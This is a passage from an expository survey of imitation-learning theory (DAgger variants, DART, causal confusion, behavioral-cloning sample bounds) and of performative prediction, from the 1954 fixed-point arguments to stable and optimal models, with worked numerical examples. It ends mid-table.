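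Collecting this additional information takes many more steps. A kart lap of 1,000 steps gives DAgger 1,000 labeled states but gives AggreVaTe the cost of only one action. The engineers also need to know the costs, and in imitation learning they often don't. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with a few rounds of AggreVaTe.

AggreVaTe can also underestimate the learner's future costs, because its cost-to-go assumes that the expert will be in control. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two routes to a destination, a short one along a narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the narrow road without trouble. No policy in the learner's class can stay on it, but some could manage the longer route. AggreVaTe will still favour the narrow road, because the expert's cost-to-go is lower there, and the learner will eventually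 fall off.

### The last policy

Both algorithms are guaranteed only to produce at least one good policy in the sequence. Finding it requires testing all of them, so many practitioners keep the last one because it was trained on the most data. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that keeping the last policy can fail badly.

In their example, a policy is a single number x, and the system takes the action x twice. The first action moves the system to the state θx, where θ is a fixed constant. The cost is the squared difference between this state and the second action. The policy x = 0 is in the class and has zero cost. Now suppose that θ = 10 and training starts from x = 1. The system reaches the state 10, where the expert's action is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. This policy leads to the state 100, and the next update sets x to the average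 of 10 and 100, which is 55. That leads to the state 550, and the average of 10, 100 and 550 is 220. The cost of a policy is 81x², so it rises from 81 to almost four million in three updates.

With θ below 1, the same procedure converges to x = 0. Here θ measures how strongly a change in the policy moves the states, and research on performative prediction later derived a similar condition for repeated retraining. The example also shows a weakness in the premise about the policy class. A perfect policy exists, but no single policy fits the states 10, 100 and 550 together, so the error of the best policy in hindsight is large. Cheng and Boots recommend regularisation to stabilise the sequence when θ is too large.

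### Labeling without control

In the original DAgger algorithm, the expert is a function that returns the correct action for any state. People find it harder to provide these actions than to do the task themselves. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), a small drone flew on its learned policy while a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done. The drone did not respond to the joystick, so the pilot couldn't see whether a correction was too strong or too weak. According to Laskey and colleagues, the drone researchers recommended showing pilots a slowed-down video of the flight.

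In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten people taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster on a table. Each person trained the robot both by steering it through the task and by correcting its recorded movements afterwards, as in DAgger. With 60 trajectories, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials after demonstrations and 40% after corrections, a statistically significant difference. The corrections were often inconsistent. The robot also spent much of its time in awkward positions caused by its earlier errors, where the right action was complicated and of little use once the robot had learned the task.

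Letting the expert drive some of the time doesn't necessarily help. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that if control switches at random between person and learner, the steering seems to the person to respond late or not at all. People may then overcorrect, much as pilots can set an aircraft swinging by reacting too strongly to its movements. When this happens, the labels get worse and the learner learns to copy the bad steering.

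In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a person sees it getting into trouble and decides to take over. The person then has sole control until the vehicle is safe again, and presses a button to return control to the learner. The training set consists of the initial demonstrations and the person's actions during these recoveries, so every label comes from someone who was driving at the time.

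Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave around. Each method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human labels were deteriorating. They then repeated the comparison with a real car and simulated obstacles:

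| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging from the published rates, each row covers about a kilometre of driving. A difference of one collision and one departure between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance, and Kelly and colleagues treat the road test only as a reason for further testing.

Kelly and colleagues also used the interventions to set a threshold for danger. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the person took over. The threshold was the average disagreement in the later interventions. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started from a state above the threshold as from one below it.

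Letting a person decide when to take over removes part of DAgger's theoretical support, because the labels no longer cover all the states the learner visits. If the person doesn't notice a problem, it gets no label. Kelly and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. Liu and colleagues add that people are inconsistent about when they step in. They propose a rule by which the expert takes over only if the learner's action would cost at least p more than the expert's. The loss is then at most pH + δεH², where δ is the share of steps on which the expert takes over. Raising p reduces the number of interventions but lets more small errors through. Applying the rule exactly, however, would require knowing the expert's cost-to-go.

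### Noise in the demonstrations

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, raise three objections to DAgger: correcting a robot is tedious for people, running a half-trained policy on a physical robot can be dangerous, and refitting the policy after every round takes a lot of computing. In their method, Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, the expert, not the learner, controls the robot throughout data collection while software adds random disturbances to the controls. These repeatedly push the robot slightly off course, and the expert brings it back, so the recordings contain recoveries. Unlike the van in Pomerleau's shifted images, the robot is actually off course, and the expert's corrections supply the labels.

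The disturbances should resemble the trained policy's errors, which are unknown until training ends. Laskey and colleagues therefore estimate these errors in stages. They collect some demonstrations, fit a provisional policy, and measure how its actions differ from the expert's on held-out demonstrations. For Gaussian noise, they use the average size and direction of these differences to set the covariance matrix of the disturbances for the next batch. They can also scale the noise up if they expect the final policy to make larger errors on its own states.

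Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained neural network as the expert. It matched DAgger's final performance on all four. Collecting data was also less risky with DART on the most complex robot, a humanoid with 17 controls. The noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. Noise that was equal in every direction, and not fitted to the learner's errors, performed poorly.

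Four people then taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. For each method, they gave 10 demonstrations without noise and 30 at that method's noise level. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after behavioral cloning and 79% after DART. With twice as much noise, it succeeded in 72%, possibly because the disturbances made the task too hard for the people.

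The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. Laskey and colleagues bound the self-induced shift by a quantity that depends on how unlikely the learner's trajectories are under the expert's policy. Without noise, a deterministic expert would never produce a trajectory with an error in it, so the bound is infinite. Gaussian noise makes every action possible, so the bound becomes finite, but the bound may still be too large to be informative. The proof also assumes the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which Laskey and colleagues concede may be untrue of people. They expect no benefit from noise when the learner can represent the expert's policy perfectly and has enough data to learn it, though they consider this case unlikely in practice.

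## Whether imitation errors must compound (2019–2025)

DAgger and its successors repair a cloned policy but don't address why it learned the wrong response. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) proposed an explanation in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, using the example of two cloned drivers with the same network design. One sees the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on with the brake. The other sees the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

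The light is an effect of braking, so switching it on by hand would not make the expert brake. But in the recordings it accompanies braking so closely that a policy can rely on it and ignore the pedestrian ahead. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, or causal confusion, in which the policy responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause. Such a policy, like one that repeats its previous action, does well on held-out recordings but fails once it operates the brake itself.

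### More information, worse control

A sign of causal confusion is that a policy gets worse when given extra input. De Haan and colleagues looked for this in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One received only the ordinary observations, while the other also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen.

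All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained on ordinary observations approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the ordinary one but scored worse in play.

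De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| Policy's input | Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

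The policy with the history predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but drove worse. Collision counts varied so much between runs that the two policies' ranges overlap, but the policy with the history also did worse on the other driving measures.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert uses. They train a network to imitate the expert with a random subset of the inputs masked each time, so that it contains a policy for every subset. They then search for the best subset, either by running the policies and comparing their total rewards or by asking the expert about the states on which the policies disagree most. On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked on both, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands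 on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert did not help on the Atari games.

The search depends on inputs that separate the causes from everything else. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several features, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the remedy only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves.

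Researchers later looked for remedies that need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading input is the previous action, which a policy can infer from a series of observations. Because that input is known in advance, the policy can be trained entirely offline. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recorded human gaze to direct the policy's attention to the relevant parts of an image.

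### The objection to the causal diagnosis

Spencer and colleagues agree that the failure occurs but dispute De Haan and colleagues' explanation, which treats the previous state and action as a confounder of the present state and action. A *confounder* is a factor that influences two things and so makes them go together even if neither affects the other. Spencer and colleagues reply that a confounder creates a lasting problem only if it goes unrecorded, and in these experiments the demonstrations include every variable. Given unlimited data on every combination of inputs, ordinary cloning would learn the right response to each. They therefore attribute the failure to a shortage of data or a policy class that can't represent the expert, and regard it as another case of covariate shift.

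Suppose a driver starts and stops braking once in a recording of 1,000 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong at only two steps, an error rate of 0.2%, but it never brakes when it drives on its own. The step where the driver starts braking is evidence against this policy, because the pedestrian is already in view and the brake light is still off. Given many more such moments and a flexible enough policy, the error can fall further only if the policy responds to the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues are right that the data can in principle reveal the mistake, but a training run that stops at 0.2% error can miss it.

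They concede that de Haan's diagnosis would be correct if the expert reacted to something missing from the recordings, such as a siren that no microphone picked up. In that case, even unlimited data would not help. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report that it gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes.

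### Three regimes of covariate shift

If errors compound because of the data or the policy class, some imitation problems should be much easier than others. Spencer and colleagues sort these problems by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and by how well the demonstrations cover the states the learner reaches.

In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy, so enough data can reduce the imitation error ε to zero, leaving no error to compound. In the *hard* regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, so some error is inevitable, and the learner can reach states that the expert never visits. The demonstrations don't cover those states, so only an expert who is available during training can supply the correct actions for them.

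Between these lies what they call the *Goldilocks* regime. The class still lacks the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. An error that is rare in the demonstrations can become at most C times as common in deployment, so the clone's error rate on its own states is at most Cε. If μ again limits the cost of one wrong action, then

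J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ min(CμεH, εH²)

With ε = 0.001, H = 1,000, μ = 1 and C = 10, the expected excess cost is at most 10, compared with 1,000 from the quadratic bound alone. At the junction with a ditch on the right, the expert never enters the ditch, so C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

Spencer and colleagues propose to remove the factor C with a simulator and the original demonstrations. Their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), runs the learner in the simulator and estimates how much more often the learner visits each recorded state than the expert did. It then retrains the learner with more weight on demonstrations of the states the learner visits relatively often, and repeats the process. One version has an excess cost of at most μH(ε + γ), where ε is the error on the reweighted demonstrations and γ is the average error in the estimated weights.

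They had no chance to show an advantage on standard benchmarks. On seven common control tasks, a plain clone trained on 25 demonstrations nearly always scored within the expert's margin of error. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the clone averaged 5,349 points and the expert 5,496. The largest gap was on Ant, where the clone averaged 3,353 and the expert 4,186, though the clone's scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. They also suggest that many real applications belong to the Goldilocks regime, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

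### How many demonstrations a task needs

These bounds start from an error rate and leave open how many demonstrations it takes to reach it. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues answered this for tasks with a finite set of states S, in which the learner keeps a separate table of actions for each step of the episode. They proved that for n demonstrations and any learning algorithm whatsoever, there is a task on which the expected excess cost is at least of order

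|S|H²/n

where |S| is the number of states. Unlike Ross and Bagnell's example, which a cloned policy solves after a single demonstration, this task defeats every learner.

The difficulty comes from states that never appear in the demonstrations. A state that occurs with probability p at a given step is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it is missing and then occurs in deployment is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most about 0.37/n for any p. With |S| states, the learner's chance of having to guess can therefore be of order |S|/n at every step. As Rajaraman and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper, a wrong guess is irreversible in the hardest tasks. By step t, the learner has gone wrong with a probability of order |S|t/n, and it then loses 1 unit of reward per step. Summing from t = 1 to H gives a total loss of order |S|H²/n.

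Behavioral cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The limit applies even to a learner that interacts with the environment for n episodes and can ask the expert about every state it reaches, because it still gets no answers about states it never reached. The limit also holds when the learner knows that the expert's policy is optimal.

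Recoverability is one of two kinds of additional assumption that help. According to Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Rajaraman's group showed that under this assumption, with separate tables for each step, interactive learners can replace the factor H² with μH but offline learners cannot.

The other is knowledge of the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. A learner that knows these probabilities can work out how to return to familiar states without seeing it done. The algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the expert wherever a demonstration exists. Elsewhere, it picks actions that bring its overall distribution of states and actions close to the expert's. Its expected performance falls short of the expert's by at most order |S|H^(3/2)/n. The 2021 paper proved that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible for tasks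 with three or more states.

With 100 states and 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, a learner needs 100 million demonstrations to reduce the excess cost to 1 if it does not know the dynamics, and about 3.2 million if it does. Knowing that the expert is optimal also becomes useful once the dynamics are known. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose loss is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithms, regardless of episode length.

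### Cloning with logarithmic loss

Engineers rarely train a separate policy for each step. A driving network applies the same weights to every camera image, so a demonstration of a bend at step 300 also teaches it how to handle a similar bend at step 700. Foster and colleagues found that when one set of parameters serves the whole episode, cloning's error need not grow quadratically with the episode's length, provided the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert's policy.

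This version of cloning chooses the policy that minimises the *logarithmic loss*. A policy π gives each action a in state s a probability π(a|s), and its loss is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded state-action pairs. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. Language models train on the same loss.

Minimising the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trajectories. Under a given policy, the probability of a complete demonstration is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. The environment's factors are the same for every candidate policy, so the policy with the lowest loss is the one under which the n complete demonstrations are most probable. Each demonstration counts as one independent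 sample, even though the steps within it depend on one another.

For a deterministic expert, the resulting policy satisfies

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Foster and colleagues call the left-hand side the *regret* and define it with rewards, but it works equally well with costs. The symbols on the right mean:

- R is the most that a whole episode can cost. If every step can cost 1, R = H. If the only cost is 1 for failing to arrive, R = 1.
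- Π is the class of candidate policies, and |Π| is the number of policies in it.
- n is the number of complete demonstrations.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, for instance because the demonstrations happened to be unrepresentative.

The horizon H affects the bound only through R and Π. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the regret is at most 0.14R, whether the episode has 50 steps or 50,000. If a policy can lose 1 at every step, the bound grows in proportion to H. Previously, only interactive methods had guaranteed linear growth for general policy classes, and only for recoverable tasks.

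### Exchanging driver and passenger

The proof counts disagreements by episode. Let ρ(π‖π′) be the probability that, when policy π controls an episode, policy π′ would choose a different action in at least one of the states visited.

If the expert drives and the clone never disagrees, the clone would have driven the same route at the same cost. If they do disagree, the clone can lose at most R. So

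J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ R · ρ(π_E‖π)

The crucial step is that the two policies can change seats:

ρ(π_E‖π) = ρ(π‖π_E)

To see why, take any trajectory and ask how probable it is that the driver follows it and the passenger agrees throughout. That is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by

π(a|s) × π′(a|s) × (probability of the next state)

Swapping the two policies doesn't change this product. Summing it over all trajectories gives the probability that the policies agree at every step, so that probability is the same whichever policy chooses the actions. So is ρ, which is 1 minus that probability. Intuitively, both policies are in the same state until they first disagree, so until then it doesn't matter which one chooses the actions.

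Per-step error rates don't have this symmetry. For the clone that leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and never steers back from the verge, the error rate over a 1,000-step episode is 0.1% on the expert's states but about 37% on its own. The self-induced shift accounts for the difference. The probability of at least one disagreement is 63% in both cases.

To bound ρ using the demonstrations, Foster and colleagues measure the difference between two trajectory distributions P and Q by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all trajectories. Here P is the clone's distribution and Q is the expert's. By a standard result, this distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n for the maximum likelihood policy, with probability at least 1 − δ. A deterministic expert never produces a trajectory on which the clone departs from it, so Q is zero for each such trajectory, which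 adds its full probability under the clone to the distance. A small distance therefore means that the clone seldom departs from the expert in an episode that it drives itself. Foster and colleagues prove that ρ(π‖π_E) is at most four times the distance. Multiplying by R gives the bound, apart from the extra 2 inside the logarithm.

The older proof has two factors of H, one for the chance of any error in the episode and one for the steps after the error. Foster and colleagues estimate that chance directly from n episodes, so they don't need the first factor, but the second remains as R. Counting errors this way is of little use with continuous actions, because a clone's steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so ρ is close to 1.

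### Reconciling the two bounds

The new result is consistent with the εH² bound, which is still tight for a policy with a known per-step error. The difference is in how small ε is after n demonstrations. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction q of episodes. If the disagreement is a single wrong turn at the junction, ε is only q/H, because the other steps are correct, and εH² equals qH. If instead the clone is wrong at every step of those episodes, ε = q, but the loss is at most εH, which is again qH. The quadratic bound combines the higher error rate of the second case with the higher loss per error of the first.

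Rajaraman's result is also consistent with the new bound. The number of candidate policies depends on *parameter sharing*, the use of the same parameters at every step. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic tables, so if one table serves the whole episode,

log|Π| = |S| log|A|

If the policy uses a separate table for each step, log|Π| is H times as large as when all steps share one table. With R = H, the bound then scales as H² again, matching the earlier lower bound. For 100 states, two actions and 1,000 steps, log|Π| is about 69 with a shared table and about 69,000 with separate tables.

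The result also depends on realizability, the assumption that Π contains the expert's policy. If the best policy in the class departs from the expert at an average rate of ε₀ per step, cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions can do worse than the expert by order RHε₀, and more demonstrations don't reduce this gap. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for logarithmic loss without the factor H, but it measures the mismatch over whole trajectories, which can grow with the length of the episode. If a crude camera forces an error on one step in a thousand, most 1,000-step episodes contain at least one error.

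The choice of loss matters less than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. If Π contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's, then any policy that makes no mistakes on the demonstrations has regret of order R log(|Π|/δ)/n, the same as with logarithmic loss. Logarithmic loss has an advantage when training stops short of a perfect fit. A shortfall of ε_opt can add RHε_opt to the regret if the loss counts wrong actions, compared with order Rε_opt for logarithmic loss. But the shortfall is averaged per step when counting wrong actions and totaled per episode for logarithmic loss, so much of the apparent difference comes from the units. A firmer advantage is that logarithmic loss also works for experts who act partly at random.

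### What interaction can still add

DAgger's guarantee for n episodes is of order μH log|Π|/n. With shared parameters, this is no better than the bound for cloning unless μ is much smaller than 1. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on cloning for every policy class. For any n and H, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner, offline or interactive, has expected regret of at least a constant times H/n. This holds even though μ = 1 and the learner knows the dynamics.

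For example, suppose each day has a 1 in n chance of fog, which lasts for the whole drive of H steps. The learner doesn't know whether the expert uses the high or the low beam in fog, and each step with the wrong beam adds 1 to the loss. After n drives, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never met fog. It then has to guess, and half the time it guesses wrong and loses H on a foggy day. The expected loss is about 0.18H/n. Having the expert in the passenger seat doesn't help, because the learner has had no foggy drive on which to ask.

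This leaves room for interaction to help with particular policy classes. Without parameter sharing, a version of DAgger with logarithmic loss replaces R with μ in the bound. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, while the right correction at the second step is simple. An offline learner has to learn the complicated rule, which takes many demonstrations, whereas DAgger can learn the correction within a few episodes even if it imitates the first step badly. In another construction, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which candidate policy the expert follows. A learner that deliberately visits that state identifies the policy almost at once, but DAgger isn't designed to seek it out. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

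### Experts who act at random

The passenger argument fails if the expert's actions are partly random. An expert who passes a tree on the left or the right with equal probability will disagree with an identical copy of itself half the time, so ρ is large even for a perfect clone. Foster and colleagues use a different proof for this case, and the leading term of the regret becomes of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n)

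Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total cost. It is zero if the expert is deterministic or if both ways round the tree are equally good, and it can be as large as R². To halve this term, the engineers need four times as many demonstrations, compared with only twice as many in the deterministic case.

If the loss at each step can be as high as 1 and σ² takes its largest value, H², the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed regret grows with H², even with shared parameters. A matching lower bound shows that the same is true for interactive learners. The growth is linear in H if no single action can raise or lower the expected total loss by more than a fixed amount. This condition is similar to recoverability but stricter, because it also limits how much an action can improve on the expert's.

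### Horizons from 50 to 500

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training clones on episodes of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider. They scaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. The experts were neural networks that took their most likely action at every step, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed realizability. On Walker2d, regret hardly depended on episode length. On BeamRider, it fell slightly as episodes got longer, possibly because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

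For text, Foster and colleagues trained a small transformer to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing each in the right order, and then trained a second transformer to imitate it. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the regret did rise with the number of symbols. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and so a larger class Π. A measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. In a simple car-racing game, both the complexity and the regret rose much less. These results fit the theory, but the complexity measure is only a proxy.

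These experiments tested cloning under the theory's conditions. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) examined a case where the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly. Their experts could see the simulator's full internal state while controlling a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The learners received only their last three observations, which weren't always enough to work out that state. Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs per setting. They scaled the rewards to keep each episode's total between 0 and 1, and divided the loss by the average error in predicting the expert's actions.

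The cloned policies' loss rose strongly with the horizon. DAgger's rose less, probably because it learned to recover. In a separate comparison of final performance, cloning was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or the humanoid, while DAgger did best on all three. Foster and colleagues had found little effect of horizon in similar tasks, so Song and colleagues suggest that horizon dependence in cloning may come mainly from misspecification, where the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, rather than from a shortage of demonstrations.

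Their theory includes a simple case in which this happens. Suppose a sensor gives an ambiguous reading with probability δ (here a noise level, not the failure probability above), and the environment moves to a random new state at every step, so earlier readings don't help. The learner then has to guess whenever a reading is ambiguous. The distance between its trajectories and the expert's is at least of order δH until it reaches its maximum, and no amount of data reduces it.

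A further experiment supports the idea that the learner's ability to predict the expert matters. Song and colleagues trained experts under different levels of random motor noise and had DAgger learners imitate them in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise were easier for learners to predict than the expert trained at 0.2, and their learners earned higher rewards, by a wide margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog. The advantage disappeared when the environment had no motor noise.

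The comparison with Foster's experiments is still indirect, because the two groups used different tasks, experts and loss functions. The loss function is unlikely to explain the different results, since Foster and colleagues found that squared error, which Song and colleagues used, did about as well as logarithmic loss on Walker2d. Causal confusion is harder to rule out. Song and colleagues mention that a clone may learn to rely on the expert's past actions. Their learners did not receive those actions directly, but three successive observations of a moving body can reveal them. A more direct test would be to train clones of the same expert on the same task, with and without the full state, and compare how their losses grow with the horizon.

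## Performative prediction and stable models (1954–2020)

Unlike an imitator, a forecaster has no expert to copy, and people who read a forecast may react in ways that change the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made accurate economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Adjusting the forecast to allow for the reaction may not solve the problem, because people would then react to the adjusted forecast.

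### The fixed-point argument

Two replies appeared in 1954. Herbert Simon studied elections, where news of a lead may win a candidate more votes (a bandwagon effect) or lose some (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They called a prediction private if the forecaster keeps it secret, so that it can't affect events, and public otherwise. They asked when a public prediction can still come true.

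Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes their model of a market. Suppliers decide what to produce based partly on the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast P. Solving the market's equations gives the actual price as a function of the forecast, p = R(P). The forecast comes true if R(P) = P, that is, if P is a *fixed point* of R.

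If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, so that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, then R(P) = P for at least one forecast. The gap R(P) − P is zero or positive at P = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and zero or negative at P = 1, because no outcome is above 1. The gap is also continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it must be zero for some P from 0 to 1. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is more general and also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

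For example, suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote after a forecast of an even split, and each point the forecast rises above 50% lowers the candidate's share by 0.3 points. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate will win 53.5%. A forecast of 53.8% would come true. If each point raised the candidate's share by 0.3 points instead, the correct forecast would be 57.1%.

Finding this number is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R, including how much people believe the forecast, and may never be able to learn it. Trial and error can help if the same situation keeps recurring. If a pollster always published the previous result as the next forecast, the forecasts would go from 55% to 53.5%, then 53.95%, and soon settle at 53.8%. But if each point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points, the correct forecast would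 be 52%, and the pollster's forecasts would go from 55% to 47.5% and then 58.8%, moving further from 52% each time.

### Doubts about continuity and usefulness

The argument greatly influenced economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in his 1961 work on rational expectations, although Modigliani and Simon both viewed that theory negatively. Some later critics thought the theorem hardly ever applies because people's reactions are so rarely continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

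A single threshold in how outcomes respond to forecasts can remove the fixed point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. A forecaster who keeps publishing the previous outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A forecast of 1/2 has the lowest squared error.

Perdomo later returned to the problem alone. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops the continuity assumption but lets the forecaster randomise. In the threshold example, the forecaster can toss a coin and publish either 1/2 or a number just below it. The outcome is then 1 half the time, so forecasts and outcomes agree on average. Perdomo also considers stricter tests, which look for errors among particular groups of people or at particular forecasts. Each test is a function c of a person's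 features x and the forecast p, and the forecaster passes if

|average of c(x, p)(y − p)| ≤ a chosen tolerance

for every c in a given collection, where y is the outcome. The constant test c = 1 only checks that forecasts and outcomes have the same average.

Perdomo's proof, like the analysis of DAgger, relies on online algorithms whose guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes. The remaining error after n observations is of order 1/√n for many useful collections of tests.

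A forecast can pass the tests without being useful. If the chance of an event always equals the published forecast, a forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated but has an expected squared error of 1/4, the highest of any possible forecast. A forecast of 0 or 1 would always be correct. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every bounded test and still have the highest possible performative risk in a comparison class. A correct published forecast is also weak evidence that the forecaster knew what would happen. Palacio-Vera models people who do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and finds that a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible.

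### From one forecast to a model

Perdomo and colleagues brought the question into machine learning in 2020. The 1954 papers concern predictions of a single number, such as a price or a vote share, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and deploying it may change people's features as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited class, such as linear functions, which may not fit the data perfectly even if nobody reacts to the predictions.

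Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this last difference is why a stable model may not be optimal. No forecast can have a smaller error than one that matches the outcome exactly, but if a stable model makes errors, another model might make smaller ones.

Let Risk(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on D(φ), the distribution that φ induces. In this notation:

- The *performative risk* of θ is Risk(θ, θ).
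- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no θ has a lower Risk(θ, θ_S).
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no θ has a lower Risk(θ, θ).
- *Repeated retraining* picks as model k + 1 the θ that minimises Risk(θ, θ_k).

The *sensitivity* s limits how strongly the data respond to the model. For any two models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ s‖θ − φ‖

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary distance between the parameters and W is the *earth mover's distance*. If each distribution were a heap of earth, W would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting amount times distance. At s = 0 the model has no effect on the data, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. The threshold example has no finite s, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast moves all the outcomes from 1 to 0.

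### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model's forecast of heads is 1/2 + θX, but the true chance also depends on θ:

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + bX + sθX

Here b is the bias the coin would have without feedback, and s is the strength of the feedback, which in this example equals the sensitivity. Let b = s = 0.2, and let the loss be the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

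If φ is the deployed model, the true chance is 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2φ)X, so the best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.2 + 0.2φ. Starting from a model with θ = 0, which always forecasts 1/2, retraining gives

0 → 0.2 → 0.24 → 0.248 → 0.2496 → …

Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. The model at 0.25 is stable, because 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. In general, the stable point is b/(1 − s).

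To find the optimum, we substitute θ for φ before minimising. The performative risk is

1/4 − 2bθ + (1 − 2s)θ²

and its minimum is at θ = b/(1 − 2s), or 1/3. The next table compares the models when X = 1. By symmetry, the errors are the same when X = −1.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit that ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
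| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
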